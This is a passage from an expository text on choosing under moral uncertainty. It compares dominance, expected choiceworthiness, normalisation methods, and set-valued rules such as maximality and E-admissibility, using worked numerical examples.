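If nobody is better or worse off for existing, then Ann is better off in the first population than in the second, Ben in the second than in the third, and Cat in the third than in the first. We get another cycle if we compare each pair of populations only by the people who exist in both. Yet all three populations contain one person at level 2 and one at level 1, so welfare alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

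### The repaired rule and its limits

MacAskill's repaired rule, Genuine Dominance over Theories, says that A beats B if some credible theories rank A above B and all the others rate the two as equal. Jane should still choose the risotto, because the theory that gives animals no value rates the meals as equal. A theory that leaves two options unranked does not rate them as equal, so the rule gives the world leader no ranking and therefore no cycle.

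We can also no longer use dominance to dismiss nihilism, because nihilism does not rate any two actions as equal. Christian Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, avoids this problem by using John Broome's definition of equality, under which two options are equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and both are better than the same things. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything, so every pair of options meets these conditions trivially. The pairs that the world leader's theories leave unranked do not meet them. For example, the person-affecting theory ranks Mine above Conserve but not above Grow, so Conserve and Grow are not equal. (The small-improvement test relies on the same fact about equality.) Tarsney can therefore set nihilism aside without bringing back the cycle.

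But even the repaired rule seldom applies. MacAskill had to stipulate that Jane would enjoy both meals equally. Someone who prefers the taste of meat has a reason to eat it, and may give credence to a theory on which that reason is decisive. Tarsney adds that a careful reasoner should give at least a little credence to almost any theory that is not self-contradictory, including theories that reverse our most confident judgements. Such a reasoner never has the certainty that strict dominance requires.

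Tarsney therefore treats dominance as an approximation. When every theory that favours B is extremely improbable, most sensible ways of weighing theories will put A first. Suppose a philanthropist can give a million dollars to either an art museum or a life-saving health programme. Tarsney thinks it very hard to believe that choosing the health programme would be morally worse, so the only serious doubt is whether it is required or merely admirable. An AI system could use dominance in the same way, but it would have to judge how improbable the opposing theories must be before it can disregard them. That threshold depends on how much is at stake, which dominance does not measure.

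### Weighing theories with gaps

The standard way to weigh theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by our credence in that theory and add up the results. The total is the action's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is our credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness it gives to A. MacAskill illustrates the idea with a doctor who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same disease, a human and two chimpanzees. The doctor thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as ours.

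- Giving the whole vial to the patient is worth 100 on either view, so its expected choiceworthiness is 100.
- Giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 or 200, so its expected choiceworthiness is also 100.
- Splitting it almost cures the patient, which is worth 99, and half-cures each chimpanzee, which is worth either nothing or another 100 in total. Its expected choiceworthiness is 149.

Splitting the drug seems right, but we could not have reached this answer by dominance, because each view ranks a different option above splitting.

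Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires theories that score actions on a common scale. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, which defends the method, accepts that expected choiceworthiness is undefined without such scores. A theory that doesn't rank two actions against each other can't supply the scores needed to compare them, so even a slight credence in that theory leaves the credence-weighted sum incomplete.

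MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, suggest filling in a theory's missing scores in every way that keeps all the comparisons the theory makes. Each result is a coherent completion of the theory, which scores every action. On their account, action A ranks above action B if A has higher expected choiceworthiness on every coherent completion of every theory we find credible. A and B are equal if they have the same expected choiceworthiness on all of them.

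Suppose the hospital gives credence p to theory L, which puts A+ four points ahead of B. It gives the rest to a theory G that leaves the pair unranked, and whose completions range from putting A+ five points ahead to putting it five points behind. On the completion worst for A+, its expected lead is

4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5.

This is positive whenever p, the confidence in L, is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. The hospital can then rank A+ over B despite the gap in G. Otherwise, the gap remains in the final ranking.

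The account cannot produce a cycle. Once we fix a completion for each theory, every action has a single expected score, so the resulting ranking is transitive, and so are the comparisons that hold in all such rankings. If the theories' completions have no limits, the gaps in any two theories can outweigh the gap in the third, so the world leader gets no ranking of the three policies and all of them are maximal.

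### When a tiny credence destroys the ranking

MacAskill and colleagues call gaps like the one in G mild, because the theory can still compare the two values when the difference in one of them is large enough. They think the few extra gaps that result are acceptable. Other theories have what they call radical incomparability, where no amount of one value makes up for a loss of another.

In their example, a person has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a radical theory on which one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. On the radical theory, one action is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The person can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. Utilitarianism scores these actions 1,000,000, 1 and 0. The radical theory ranks both kinds of help above doing nothing but doesn't rank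 them against each other.

One completion of the radical theory gives the headache a trillion points and the hundred lives a single point. The expected scores are then:

- **Saving the lives:** 0.9999 × 1,000,000 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 999,900
- **Preventing the headache:** 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000,000 ≈ 100,000,001

The headache outweighs the lives by a factor of about a hundred. On other completions the lives outweigh the headache, so the account leaves the two actions unranked. Lowering the credence does not change this, because however small it is, some completion gives the headache enough weight to compensate.

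MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability. Most important moral decisions trade one value against another, so a radical theory has gaps almost everywhere, and these gaps carry over to the final ranking. We can't easily give such theories zero credence either. MacAskill notes that a standard view in classical economics is that different people's welfare can't be compared.

One possible response, which MacAskill credits to Toby Ord, is to choose a single completion and stick to it. But nothing would stop a person from choosing the completion that favours the headache. Tarsney responds that the problem also arises outside moral uncertainty. An action with a tiny chance of infinite good and a tiny chance of infinite harm has an undefined expected value too, yet nobody concludes that investors should stop calculating expected returns. Tarsney infers that decision theory needs a general way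 to handle tiny probabilities of extreme or undefined values, such as Nicholas Smith's proposal to ignore probabilities below some threshold. That proposal would deal with a credence of 0.01 per cent in a radical theory, but it would not help someone whose credence is 10 per cent.

### Putting theories on the same scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue instead that we should not compare the trillion points with utilitarianism's million. That comparison assumes that both theories measure choiceworthiness in the same units, and we have no reason to assume this of a theory that cannot even compare two people. When theories share no units, MacAskill and colleagues rescale the scores so that every theory has the same variance (the average squared distance of its scores from their mean), which makes the scores equally spread out in every theory.

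1. Divide the utilitarian scores by a million, which changes only the units. Saving the lives scores 1, preventing the headache scores 0.000001, and doing nothing scores 0. The mean is about 1/3 and the variance about 2/9.
2. Take the completion of the radical theory that most favours the headache. It scores the headache 1, doing nothing 0, and saving the lives barely above 0, since the lives must still rank above doing nothing. Its variance is also about 2/9, so the two theories are already on the same scale.
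3. Utilitarianism puts the lives ahead by about 1, and the radical theory puts the headache ahead by about 1. The expected lead of the lives is 0.9999 − 0.0001 = 0.9998.

Every other completion is less favourable to the headache, so saving the lives ranks first on all of them. The completion with a trillion points no longer overturns this ranking, because rescaling it gives almost exactly the scores in step 2. More generally, if our credence in utilitarianism is p, saving the lives scores higher by at least about 2p − 1. The gap in the ranking returns only when the radical theory is roughly as credible as utilitarianism.

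Tarsney objected that some theories with radical gaps seem to share units with utilitarianism. For example, a theory might hold that pleasure and beauty both have value but are absolutely incomparable. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure disagrees with this theory about beauty, but the two surely agree about the value of pleasure. If we treat them as having no common scale, we ignore that agreement.

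MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are not wholly convinced that this is a mistake. For anyone who is, they suggest equalising the variance of pleasure and beauty within the second theory. We can then match the value of pleasure across the two theories without letting the gap spread. This keeps the agreement, but only by setting an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, although the theory has no such rate. MacAskill and colleagues offer the rate only as a decision aid. A system that used it would still need a separate record of the gap, or it would treat a made-up rate as part of the theory.

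Tarsney objects more broadly to methods that use only a theory's scores and ignore the reasons behind them. Suppose we are evenly divided between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values a unit of beauty as much as a unit of pleasure. Option X produces 2 units of pleasure. Option Y produces 1 unit of pleasure and 3 of beauty. The first theory puts X ahead by 1, and the second puts Y ahead by 2. If a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both theories, Y has an expected lead of half a unit. But if we equalise the theories' variance over these two options, the option each theory ranks higher leads by the same amount, so X and Y tie.

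Tarsney would rather match theories by what they have in common, such as the value of pleasure here. Theories with nothing in common can sometimes be matched through a third that shares something with each. For example, a theory on which pleasure and self-perfection both have value could connect utilitarianism with a Nietzschean ethics of self-perfection. Tarsney accepts that this fails if the two values are incomparable within the connecting theory. Matching by content is more faithful to the theories than equalising variance, but it leaves some of them incomparable with each other.

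### Settling each theory's gaps first

MacAskill's earlier thesis proposed a different solution, in which we first ask what it would be rational to do if each theory were true and then combine the answers, rather than combining the theories and then dealing with the gaps. Suppose Terry has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in nihilism, and can save a billion happy people or let them die. Either action is permissible if nihilism is true, but only saving them is permissible if utilitarianism is true. Terry should therefore save them, and the credence in nihilism doesn't change that.

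This stops gaps from spreading without inventing an exchange rate. However, it treats both sides of a gap as equally permissible within each decision, so the cycle returns when the world leader chooses between two policies at a time. Between Mine and Conserve, one theory permits only Mine and the other two permit both, so Mine wins. By the same reasoning, Conserve beats Grow and Grow beats Mine. MacAskill accepts this pattern across separate decisions. When all three policies are available at once, the person-affecting theory rules out Conserve, the environmentalist theory rules out Grow, and the egalitarian theory rules out Mine, so the policies tie if the leader has equal credence in each theory.

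### Theories that only rank

A theory without gaps can cause the same problem. Some theories seem to rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another, so there are no scores to average. The philosopher Jennifer Carr calls this the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, to distinguish it from the "easy" problem of finding a common scale for theories that do have scores.

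Two simple ways of combining the theories distort them. Applying a voting rule to the rankings alone discards information about how much is at stake, which some of the theories include. Converting ranks into scores, with 3 points for the top action, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, treats the steps between ranks as equal, which a theory that only ranks actions does not imply.

Carr doubts that many credible theories only rank options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But it could not imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller gift while the smaller gift is only a little worse than the larger one. Carr calls that absurd. A more plausible theory would allow some rough comparisons of these differences without assigning exact numbers.

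Carr represents such theories with a set of scoring functions instead of a single one. Chile's latitude is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south. Similarly, a theory may support a range of scores for an action even when we are certain about what the theory says. If a theory only ranks actions, the set contains every scoring function that preserves its ranking.

This brings back the infection. Suppose the hospital has 99 per cent credence in a theory that puts A+ ten points ahead of B, and 1 per cent in one that merely ranks B above A+. Some scorings of the second theory put B more than 990 points ahead, enough to outweigh the first, while others put it barely ahead. The actions are therefore unranked even though both theories rank them. Carr accepts that the usable rules would generally be extraordinarily permissive about such theories, prohibiting only dominated actions. In Carr's view, if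 that seems too permissive in a particular case, we may have the wrong rule, or the theory may contain more information than we thought.

When we use sets of scores, we must also decide which scorings of one theory go with which scorings of another. In one of Carr's examples, we think two theories equally likely, and each has two acceptable ways of scoring options X and Y. The numbers below reproduce Carr's averages.

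| Option | First theory, scoring 1 | First theory, scoring 2 | Second theory, scoring 1 | Second theory, scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If we pair the two theories' scoring 1s, X averages 4.5 and Y averages 1. If we pair their scoring 2s, X averages 0 and Y averages 2, so neither option is ahead in both cases. But if we pair each theory's scoring 1 with the other's scoring 2, X averages 2.5 in one combination and 2 in the other, while Y averages 1.5 in both, so X wins. Neither theory seems to determine which pairing is correct.

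The coherent-completion account allows every combination, which avoids an arbitrary choice but can create gaps in the ranking that shouldn't be there. Carr describes a case where we are sure that either generosity or thrift has moral value but don't know which. A small gift would show some of both, and it beats a slightly more enjoyable alternative on every sensible combination. Allowing every combination adds one in which the gift gains nothing from generosity if generosity matters, and nothing from thrift if thrift matters. The alternative wins on that combination, so the gift no longer ranks first. Carr prefers to assign credences directly to claims about how the available actions compare, rather than to whole theories.

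Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, also blames how the standard method assigns values to options. Makins proposes that a person ask how much they would desire an option, supposing that a given theory is true. This could put every theory on the person's own single scale, but an AI system would then need someone's desires to set that scale.

The impossibility results in Côté's *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) cast doubt on the whole search for a rule. They start from "reasonable and extremely minimal" definitions of a moral theory and imply that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results. The journal later issued a correction because it had printed the wrong abstract, but the notice mentions no change to the results.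 Defenders of expected choiceworthiness already concede that it is undefined for theories without comparable scores, but the first conclusion goes further. They could respond by counting fewer things as moral theories, but would then have to explain why a person should give the excluded views no credence. The second conclusion applies to every method in this section, so a designer may have to choose which pathology to accept.

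## Rules that return a set of acceptable actions

Suppose we can score every action under each moral theory, but reason does not settle how much weight each theory should get. Different actions may then have the highest overall score under different weightings. One response is a rule that rejects some actions and returns the rest as a set of acceptable actions. The best-known rules of this kind are interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility.

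Decision theorists developed these rules for making choices without knowing the exact probabilities. Health economists face the same problem when they can only bound a treatment's expected benefit. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) lists interval dominance and maximality among the ways to choose in such cases. The mathematics stays the same if we replace the unknown probabilities of events with the unsettled weights of theories.

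With two theories, let w be the weight on theory one, so that theory two gets 1 − w. The overall score of an action a has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, with weights in place of credences:

S(a, w) = w × CW₁(a) + (1 − w) × CW₂(a)

The three rules use this score as follows:

- **Interval dominance** rejects a if some rival's lowest score is above a's highest score. In symbols, some b has min S(b, w) > max S(a, w), where w ranges over the admissible weightings.
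- **Maximality** rejects a if some single rival beats it under every admissible weighting. In symbols, some b has S(b, w) > S(a, w) for every admissible w.
- **E-admissibility** keeps a only if it comes top, alone or tied, under at least one admissible weighting. In symbols, some admissible w has S(a, w) ≥ S(b, w) for every rival b.

An action is maximal if, for each rival, it does at least as well under some admissible weighting, which may differ from rival to rival. An action is E-admissible if it does at least as well as all its rivals under a single admissible weighting. Every E-admissible action is therefore maximal, and every maximal action also survives interval dominance.

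The philosopher Isaac Levi developed E-admissibility in the 1970s. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, also traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Peter Walley adopted maximality in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, and Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, credits the term "maximal" to Sen's work on social choice. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, reports that Henry Kyburg discussed an early form of interval dominance. That form kept an action only if its lowest score at least matched every rival's highest, so it often returned no actions, a problem the version above avoids.

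### Six actions and two theories

Troffaes compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. We can turn this into a moral example by replacing the chance of heads with w, the weight on theory one, and the bets with actions. The admissible weightings are then all values of w from 0.28 to 0.70.

| Action | Theory one | Theory two | Lowest overall score | Highest overall score | Comes top when w is |
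|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 2/3 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.40 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | never |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | never |

No action does at least as well as another under both theories, so dominance alone rejects nothing.

Interval dominance rejects only action 4. Action 5 scores 2.35 under every weighting, while action 4 never scores more than 2.30. Every other action reaches at least 2.35 under some weighting, so the acceptable set contains actions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

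Maximality rejects action 4 for the same reason, and it also rejects action 6. Action 1's lead over action 6 is 0.3 − 0.4w, which falls to 0.02 when w rises to 0.70. Action 1 therefore always beats action 6, although their ranges overlap almost completely. The acceptable set is now 1, 2, 3 and 5.

E-admissibility keeps only the actions that come top somewhere in the range, which are 1, 2 and 3.

These answers assume that the two theories measure choiceworthiness on a common scale. If we double all of theory two's scores and keep the same range of w, action 3 never scores below 3.3 and action 1 never scores above 2.8, so all three rules exclude action 1. Without a common scale, the doubling would be a meaningless change of units, yet it would still change which actions the rules allow. Set-valued rules therefore still require comparisons between theories, even though they don't require exact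 weights.

A designer who is unsure of the exchange rate between theories can widen the range of weights to allow for this. For maximality and E-admissibility, doubling theory two's scores has the same effect as moving the range of w to about 0.16–0.54. A range of 0.16–0.70 would therefore cover both exchange rates, but widening the range may add actions to the acceptable set and never removes any.

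### The dispute over action 5

Action 5 is acceptable under maximality but not under E-admissibility. Action 2 beats it when w is below about 0.41, and action 3 beats it when w is above 0.35. Some rival therefore beats action 5 at every value of w, but no single rival beats it at all of them.

Troffaes gives a reason to reject it. Suppose we hold a lottery that gives action 2 a 20 per cent chance and action 3 an 80 per cent chance. Its expected score is

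- 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 under theory one, and
- 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 under theory two.

The lottery scores 2.4 under every weighting, 0.05 more than action 5. No lottery can outscore an E-admissible action under every weighting. Under at least one weighting, no rival scores higher than that action, so no average of the rivals' scores can be higher either.

If the lottery is one of the available options, maximality rejects action 5 too. The two rules always agree when every lottery over the actions is available, and according to Levi, Walley thought it reasonable to assume that every lottery is. Levi replied that such cases are the exception, and that if all lotteries were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. An AI system can easily generate a random number, but a hospital might not let it choose a patient's treatment at random.

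Levi also argued that maximality ignores relevant information. His example involves an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does, and a third option is to refuse both. The first bet has a positive expected value when the probability is above 45 per cent, and the second when it is below 55 per cent. Whatever the probability, at least one bet is better than refusing, so E-admissibility rules out refusing.

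If each bet instead wins only $45 and loses $55, both bets have a negative expected value when the probability is between 45 and 55 per cent. Refusing is then best, so refusal becomes E-admissible. Maximality permits all three options in both versions because it compares options only in pairs, and no pair is ranked in either version. Levi thinks a rational agent should treat the two versions differently.

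Bradley prefers maximality and defends it with a principle about menus. If you would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, you should be willing to choose it when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle. Action 5 beats action 2 when w is above 0.41 and beats action 3 when w is below 0.35. No value of w meets both conditions, so we may choose action 5 from either pair but not from all three. Levi accepts this result because, on his view, to choose an action is to judge it best under one admissible weighting, and a weighting that ranks action 5 above action 2 need not rank it above action 3.

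Bradley also asks why the lottery should count against action 5 when nobody has offered us the lottery. Another reason for doubt is that the lottery leads one time in five to action 2, which scores 0 under theory one, whereas action 5 scores 2.35 under both theories. People who want a compromise that doesn't score badly under either theory may prefer action 5, which the worst-case rule also selects. Action 5's lower expected score is decisive only if we should judge a lottery over moral outcomes by its average score.

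The disagreement can be a matter of degree. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a criterion that lets a user set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility. On a simple measure, action 5 departs very little. When w is 0.40, it scores only 0.05 less than actions 2 and 3, which tie for the top with 2.4.

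### Why ranges are not enough

Interval dominance can fail to reject an action even when another is better under every theory, which is a more basic fault than either of the other rules has. Suppose we improve action 3 by 0.01 under both theories. The new action, 3+, is better under every weighting, so maximality and E-admissibility both reject action 3. But 3+ ranges from 2.29 to 2.71 and action 3 ranges from 2.28 to 2.70. Because these ranges overlap, interval dominance cannot rank 3+ above action 3. The improvement would have to exceed 0.42, the width of the range. In the hospital example, the rule could likewise fail to rank A+ above A, the one comparison that everybody accepts.

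Interval dominance fails because it compares the best case for one action with the worst case for the other, even though the two cases occur under different weightings. Joshua Gert's interval model of value has the same problem because it applies the same test to strengths of preference instead of scores. As Rabinowicz explains in *Value Relations* (2008), Gert holds that one item is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it. Reasonable people can favour the same item more or less strongly, so Gert gives each item a range of permissible strengths of preference. x is then better than y only if the bottom of x's range is above the top of y's.

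Rabinowicz tests the model on a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa. A $100 bonus makes either trip better than the same trip without it, but suppose it does not make either trip better than the other. No assignment of ranges can reproduce these judgements:

1. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it, so its lowest strength is above plain Australia's highest.
2. In the same way, the lowest strength for South Africa with the bonus is above plain South Africa's highest.
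3. One of the plain trips has a highest strength at least equal to the other's. Suppose it is Australia.
4. Then the lowest strength for Australia with the bonus is also above plain South Africa's highest, so the model ranks Australia with the bonus above plain South Africa. That contradicts the assumption.

If South Africa has the higher maximum, then South Africa with the bonus ranks above Australia without it, by the same reasoning. The model can therefore represent a small improvement to one of two unranked items, but not to both.

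Rabinowicz thinks more natural ranges would be about 10 to 30 for a plain trip and 11 to 31 for the same trip with the bonus. These ranges suggest a weaker test, which ranks x above y if both ends of x's range are higher. But this test can rank actions that should stay unranked. In the six-option example, action 2's range of 1.20 to 2.88 is higher at both ends than action 1's range of 1.12 to 2.80, so the test puts action 2 above action 1. Yet when w is 0.70, action 1 scores 2.80 and action 2 only 1.20. Rabinowicz describes the same problem in terms of preferences. Separate ranges don't record which preference strengths go together, so they allow a strong preference for the worse item to be combined with a weak one for the better item.

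Rabinowicz starts with permissible rankings of all the items together. One item is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking. He traces the basic idea to Sen, who used it to combine rankings that reflect different values. If each admissible weighting gives one ranking, this method produces the partial ranking that maximality uses.

Rabinowicz also uses this approach to define parity. Two items are on a par if one permissible ranking puts the first higher and another puts the second higher, as is the case for actions 2 and 3. He calls two items "incomparable" only if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked, which is a narrower use of the word than in the hospital example. No two of the six actions are incomparable in his sense, because each weighting ranks them all.

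Chang reached a similar conclusion about Gert's model in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), which proves that an interval representation of value is incompatible with parity. Gert later agreed in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* that the original model had serious formal problems, and offered an improved one.

### What the axioms and the computing costs add

Examples like action 5 could be oddities, but a theorem shows that the conflict between maximality and E-admissibility is general. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, starts with conditions on choices and works out which rule they lead to. Three of them matter here:

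- **The Archimedean condition** combines several consistency requirements. Its central idea is that if one option is better than another, it is still better after we subtract some small enough amount from its score.
- **The binary condition** makes an option acceptable in a larger set exactly when it is acceptable against each rival separately.
- **The mixing condition** says, roughly, that if we would reject an option once mixtures of its rivals were available, we should already reject it when only the rivals are available.

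De Bock proves that choices meet the Archimedean and binary conditions exactly when they follow maximality for some set of probability distributions. Choices meet the Archimedean and mixing conditions exactly when they follow E-admissibility for some such set. Choices that meet all three conditions maximise expected utility under a single distribution.

In the moral case, a single distribution means a single value of w, so anyone who treats more than one weighting as admissible must give up either the binary condition or the mixing condition. The binary condition requires keeping action 5 because it is acceptable against each rival taken separately, but the mixing condition requires rejecting it because the lottery beats it. The theorem does not settle which condition to abandon, but it shows that no set-valued rule could satisfy all three.

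Interval dominance needs less computation than maximality, which is a reason to use it despite its faults. When there are many theories, finding an action's lowest or highest score means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, explain that interval dominance needs 2k − 1 linear programs for k actions. We find every action's lowest score, pick the action whose lowest score is greatest, and check whether each other action's highest score at least equals that score. Maximality compares actions in pairs and, according to Troffaes, needs k² − k programs. With a thousand actions, that is 999,000 programs instead of 1,999.

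Troffaes therefore suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since the other two rules would reject anything it rejects. E-admissibility needs only k programs, although each has more constraints. In problems with several steps, interval dominance loses its advantage because it does not work with dynamic programming, a much faster method that solves a problem backwards from its last step.

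With only two theories, all three rules take little computation. Every score changes linearly with w, so for interval dominance and maximality we only need to check the two ends of the range. Checking the ends is not enough for E-admissibility. Action 3 scores highest only in the middle of the range, so a system that checked only 0.28 and 0.70 would wrongly reject it.

### Is the acceptable set too large?

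The main objection to set-valued rules is that they may reject too few actions to guide choice. Bradley defends maximality but grants that it is perhaps too permissive. He considers two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays slightly more than £1, but only if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the second bet pays £1.01, it has the higher expected value only when the coin's chance of landing heads is above about 99.9 per cent. Unless we can rule out such a coin, both maximality and E-admissibility allow us to take the second bet.

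Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds the same problem in a choice between two charities. A donor who wants only to do the most good can give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation or the Against Malaria Foundation. The malaria charity seems clearly better, because by one estimate it saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child.

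Mogensen argues that the indirect effects make this much less clear. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies disagree about the size of this drop in births, and it is unclear whether a larger population would be good or bad. A change in population could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. So many future lives are at stake that even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved now. If the evidence is this ambiguous, at least one reasonable probability distribution favours Make-A-Wish. Maximality then does not require the donor to prefer the malaria charity.

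Mogensen expects similar results for other health charities in poor countries and doubts that attempts to reduce extinction risk would fare better. The problem can also arise in AI policy. *a note against the maximality rule* describes an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 45 to 65 per cent. If the pause would otherwise increase the risk by the same amount, maximality ranks neither pausing nor continuing above the other, although three quarters of the range favours a pause.

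With only two options, the two rules agree, so switching to E-admissibility makes no difference. With more options, it might exclude Make-A-Wish. If the worry is that malaria nets lead to harmful population growth, a family-planning charity should do more good than granting wishes. If every such worry has a charity that addresses it, Make-A-Wish never ranks first, just like action 5. But Mogensen is unsure whether suitable charities exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

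One reply is that a large set results from the range of probabilities, not from the rule. In the six-option example, if we narrow w to between 0.45 and 0.60, all three rules keep only action 3. If we allow every value from 0 to 1, maximality keeps all six actions and E-admissibility keeps four. Mogensen concedes that nobody can prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be spread widely enough to include one that favours Make-A-Wish, and that his argument relies on intuition here. Better evidence or argument might narrow the range, but this reply gives little help where we can expect neither, as with effects that unfold over thousands of years.

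In a related reply, *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates admissible probability distributions from inadmissible ones, so extreme distributions should not settle the verdict. Few people could justify a precise upper limit for w, yet Action 1 depends on one. It comes top only when w is at least two thirds, so if we lower the limit from 0.70 to 0.66, it is no longer acceptable under either maximality or E-admissibility.

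We could instead give weightings near the edge less influence. But if we expressed that influence in numbers and averaged over all the weightings, we would get a single value of w and a complete ranking. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against this step on the grounds that someone with indeterminate beliefs has suspended judgement, which differs from being unsure which exact number is correct. A designer can still test, without averaging, how the acceptable set changes when the limits move slightly, and treat action 1 as a much less secure member than action 3.

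Mogensen defends maximality by objecting that any other rule that compares actions in pairs by their expected value must sometimes rank one above another even though it does not have the higher expected value under every admissible distribution. Mogensen does not insist that maximality is correct, and is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice. The difficulty is to find a decision theory that supports this belief, gives serious weight to the distant future and does not understate our uncertainty.

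It also matters whether we read the acceptable set as endorsing the options in it or merely as rejecting those outside it, a distinction Bradley draws. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not said that the remaining dishes are equally good, or even that all of them are worth ordering. De Bock likewise treats the options in the set as ones that the available information does not allow us to choose between. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory*, by Schervish et al., explains that Levi's theory applies E-admissibility first and then other considerations, such as how secure an option is.

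On this reading, a large set means that the decision is unfinished, not that every action in the set is recommended. An AI system that tells a donor that both charities are "acceptable" could easily mislead them. It could accurately say instead that it has found no conclusive reason to reject either. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about medical decisions, noting that maximality and E-admissibility yield a single value only with an added convention for selecting or reporting an option.

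## Rules that always return a single action

A hospital with two acceptable policies still has to adopt one of them. Some rules skip the acceptable set and select one action directly, apart from the occasional exact tie. We can compare four simple ones on the six-option example, in which w, the weight on theory one, can be anything from 0.28 to 0.70. One of them uses regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the highest score available under the same weighting:

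R(a, w) = max S(b, w) − S(a, w)

Here b ranges over all the available actions, including a itself.

| Rule | Selects the action with | Working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | the largest min S(a, w) | 2.35, against 2.28 for action 3 | Action 5 |
| Best-case | the largest max S(a, w) | 2.88, against 2.80 for action 1 | Action 2 |
| Minimax regret | the smallest max R(a, w) | 2.88 − 2.35 = 0.53, against 0.60 for action 3 | Action 5 |
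| Midpoint | the largest S(a, 0.49) | 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, against 2.35 for action 5 | Action 3 |

Together, the rules select three different actions, all of them maximal. Troffaes proves that the worst-case choice is always maximal and that the best-case choice is always both maximal and E-admissible. To choose one of several maximal actions, each rule has to add something to the partial ranking that neither moral theory supplies. The worst-case rule adds pessimism about the weights, the best-case rule adds optimism about them, minimax regret adds an aversion to missed opportunities, and the midpoint rule adds an exact weight.

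A designer can also mix the worst and best cases by setting a degree of pessimism, h, and scoring each action as h times its lowest score plus (1 − h) times its highest. Action 2 then wins when h is below 1/7, action 3 when h is between 1/7 and 5/6, and action 5 when h is above 5/6. The choice of h therefore determines which moral theory's preferred action is chosen. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a normative decision.

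The midpoint is less neutral than it may seem, because it depends on how we describe the range. If we describe the same weights by the ratio of theory one's weight to theory two's, the range runs from about 0.39 to 2.33, and its midpoint corresponds to a w of about 0.58 instead of 0.49. Action 3 wins either way, but in a closer case the winning action would depend on which description we used.

Another option is to estimate the weights. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a system that represents a moral dilemma as a distribution over ethical theories, using a benchmark of 450 cases and 15 sub-theories. Such a system could supply an exact w, but that precision wouldn't show that neighbouring values are unreasonable.

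All four rules also need the two theories' scores to be on the same scale. If we double theory two's scores, the worst-case rule switches from action 5 to action 3, minimax regret from action 5 to action 2, and the midpoint rule from action 3 to action 2, while the best-case rule still returns the same action.

### Deciding on little information

If we know nothing about the weights, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst-case rule ranks each action by the lower of its scores under the two theories. Action 5 still wins, with 2.35 against 2 for action 3, while maximality keeps all six actions. Troffaes notes that the worst-case and best-case rules usually select a single action even under complete ignorance, so someone who sees only the selected action can't tell how much was known about the weights.

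New knowledge can also bring back an action that the rule had rejected. If we narrow w to between 0.45 and 0.60, action 3's lowest score rises to 2.45, and the rule returns action 3 instead of action 5. Under the set-valued rules, narrowing the range can only remove actions.

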